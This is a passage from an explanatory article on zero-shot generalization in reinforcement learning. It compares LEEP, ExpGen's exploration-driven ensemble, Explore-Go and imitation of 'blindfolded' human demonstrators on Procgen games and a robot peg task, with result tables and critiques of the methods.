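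The gains do not extend to every game. In a later comparison with 25 million training steps, LEEP scored 6.6 in Maze and 4.5 in Heist, but only 3.2 in StarPilot, where PPO scored 24.9. LEEP scored 5.3 even on the StarPilot training levels, so it had barely learned the game. One likely reason is that its four policies split the training steps, leaving about 6 million for each.

### Exploring when the agents disagree

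When its policies disagree, LEEP acts more randomly, which is an inefficient way to search a maze. ExpGen, short for "Explore to Generalize", instead switches to a policy trained to explore:

1. PPO trains an explorer with a memory on the 200 levels. The explorer ignores the game's own reward and earns more for reaching frames unlike those it has already seen in the episode.
2. PPO separately trains ten agents without memory to maximize the game's reward.
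3. On a new level, each of the ten agents proposes an action at every step. If enough of them agree, ExpGen takes that action.
4. Otherwise, the explorer takes over for a random number of steps, usually only a few. The random number helps prevent ExpGen from moving back and forth between two positions forever.

The explorer's reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = \ln \lVert s_t - s'_t \rVert,$$

where $s_t$ is the current frame, reduced to 21 by 21 pixels, and $s'_t$ is the second most similar earlier frame in the same episode. Maximizing the sum of these rewards approximately maximizes the entropy of the states the agent visits, so it spreads its visits as evenly as it can. In Maze, the explorer learns to avoid the cheese, because reaching it would end the episode.

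The third step of the argument predicts that this behaviour carries over to new levels better than reward-seeking does. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* compares the two with 200 training levels, expressing each generalization gap as a percentage of the training score:

| Game | Explorer | Reward-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

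The explorer had the smaller percentage gap in every Procgen game except Ninja. Its gap in Maze is uncertain because another table in the paper implies 7.7 percent for what appears to be the same setting, but 7.7 percent is still far below 38.8 percent.

The explorer had also learned to explore well. In a related test in Maze, its exploration score was over 90 percent of that achieved by a program that follows the right-hand wall, and it covered the whole maze in 70 percent of cases.

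The researchers suggest that the explorer generalizes because its policy contains no information about the training levels' rewards. This isn't strictly true in Maze, where the explorer has to recognize the cheese to avoid it. But it doesn't need a separate route to the cheese for each level, so it has less to memorize. The explorer's memory can't explain the result, since adding memory to the reward-seeking PPO agent raised its training score in Maze from 9.1 to 9.5 but lowered its score on unseen mazes from 5.6 to 5.4.

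### How much exploration adds

ExpGen reached the cheese in 83 percent of unseen mazes and the gem in 74 percent of unseen Heist levels. The researchers also replaced the ten PPO agents with ten IDAAC agents. The table gives average returns on unseen levels. Its PPO scores differ slightly from those in the first table.

| Game | PPO | IDAAC | LEEP | ExpGen with PPO | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
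| Maze | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Climber | 5.4 | 8.3 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 18.5 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 23.3 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 23.6 |

In Maze, ExpGen with PPO has a larger generalization gap than IDAAC (1.3 points compared with 0.8) but scores 2.7 points higher on new levels. In BigFish and Plunder, IDAAC scores far higher than ExpGen with PPO. Combining ExpGen with IDAAC keeps IDAAC's scores in those two games and adds most of the gains from exploration in Maze and Heist. Across all sixteen games, the combination scores higher than IDAAC in ten and lower in four, including Dodgeball, though many of the differences are small.

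The large gain in Maze comes mainly from the explorer. When the researchers replaced it with random actions, the score fell from 8.2 to 6.2, not far above PPO's 5.6. They also trained a single agent on a mixture of the game's reward and the exploration reward. At its best setting, this agent outperformed PPO but not ExpGen.

The improvement needs far more training. Ten agents trained for 25 million steps each use 250 million steps, and the explorer needs its own training. However, an ensemble of four scored 8.0 in Maze, nearly as much as the 8.2 of an ensemble of ten. The version with random actions shows that training many agents isn't enough by itself.

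The number of agents that must agree on an action in ExpGen also varies by game, from one to eight out of ten. In StarPilot, FruitBot, BossFight, CoinRun and Leaper, only one is needed, so any proposed action passes and the explorer never acts. If the researchers chose these numbers using the scores they report, the results will be somewhat too favourable. They also don't report how often a simple wall-follower that takes the cheese when it finds it would succeed, so the score of 83 percent could reflect thorough searching more than an ability to work out a route through new mazes.

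Exploration can be dangerous in games where one wrong move ends the episode. The ExpGen paper suggests that the algorithm could also train an ensemble to predict advantages and avoid moves predicted to be harmful.

*Explore-Go* (2024) instead adds phases of pure exploration to the training episodes, lasting up to 200 steps in Procgen. On unseen levels, it appeared to help only in BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot. In these games the other objects move, so even an agent that hardly moves encounters varied situations. The researchers therefore suspect that their explorer was not very good, so it is unclear how much a better one would help in Maze.

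### Learning from players who can't see the maze

Exploration can also come from human players. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, trained networks to imitate people, without using any reward. They recruited 20 volunteers, who played 200 levels each of Maze and Heist twice, once seeing the whole level and once with a mask hiding everything except a small area around the agent. The diameter of this area was one eighth of the screen's width in Maze and one sixth in Heist.

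The networks received the full, unmasked images whichever round they learned from, so the two sets of training data differed in how people played, not in what was visible. Each network also had a memory, because a player who is searching has to remember where they have been.

With 200 training levels, both imitators came close to the maximum score on those levels. On unseen levels, the score of the network that imitated masked players rose during training, while that of the other network fell slightly. A separate Maze experiment used 100 training levels and ten seeds:

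| Players imitated | Recorded games | Recorded steps | Return on unseen mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full view | 2,000 | 57,166 | 3.35 |
| Full view, more games | 4,608 | 115,290 | 3.65 |
| Masked view | 2,000 | 103,238 | 6.37 |

The masked players took 51.6 steps per maze on average, compared with 28.6 for players who saw everything. Longer games provide more training data, but doubling the data from full-view players barely helped (second row). The agent trained to imitate the masked players still scored well below ExpGen's 8.3, though it learned from half as many levels and only about 100,000 steps.

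The second row doesn't control for where the players went. People who see the whole maze take nearly the same short route each time, so further games add few new positions. Masked players also enter dead ends and come back out, so their imitator has examples of recovering from a wrong turn. Those examples could help even if the players' lack of information were irrelevant. Starting full-view players from random positions in each maze would test this explanation.

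The result also looks very different from that of the hidden-maze experiment, where agents that couldn't see the walls memorized their levels. Those agents played the same mazes repeatedly and could learn which route worked in each. The volunteers played each masked level once, so they had little choice but to search.

Zisselman and colleagues also had a robot arm insert pegs into matching holes, with the researchers themselves as demonstrators. They tried hiding the shape of the hole and, in other sessions, adding random noise to the demonstrator's camera image. After training on a square and a star, the robot attempted a plus sign and an ellipse:

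| Demonstrator's view | Success with the plus sign | Success with the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate noise | 96% | 79% |
| Strong noise | 58% | 62% |
| Severe noise | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 96% |

Hiding too much is harmful because the demonstrators begin to fail. With severe noise, they succeeded in only 58 percent of attempts. The right kind of mask also depends on the task, and the researchers leave open how to choose the best amount to hide.

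They support the method with a bound on how far the imitator's return falls short of the best possible. One of its terms grows with

$$\sqrt{\frac{I(T;Z)}{m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of training tasks and $I(T;Z)$ measures how much the demonstrator's internal representation $Z$ reveals about the task $T$. Reducing this information to a quarter lowers the term as much as using four times as many tasks. Other terms cover the demonstrator's mistakes, imperfect training and the limited number of demonstrations for each task.

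The bound gives a reason to expect the effect but is too loose to predict its size. It multiplies every term by the largest possible return and by the maximum episode length, which is 500 steps in Maze. With 100 mazes and four actions, and ignoring the bound's unstated constants, the term for the demonstrator's information about the maze exceeds the largest possible return by itself unless that information is below about 0.00002 nats. Even a masked player who can see the nearest wall probably has more information than that.
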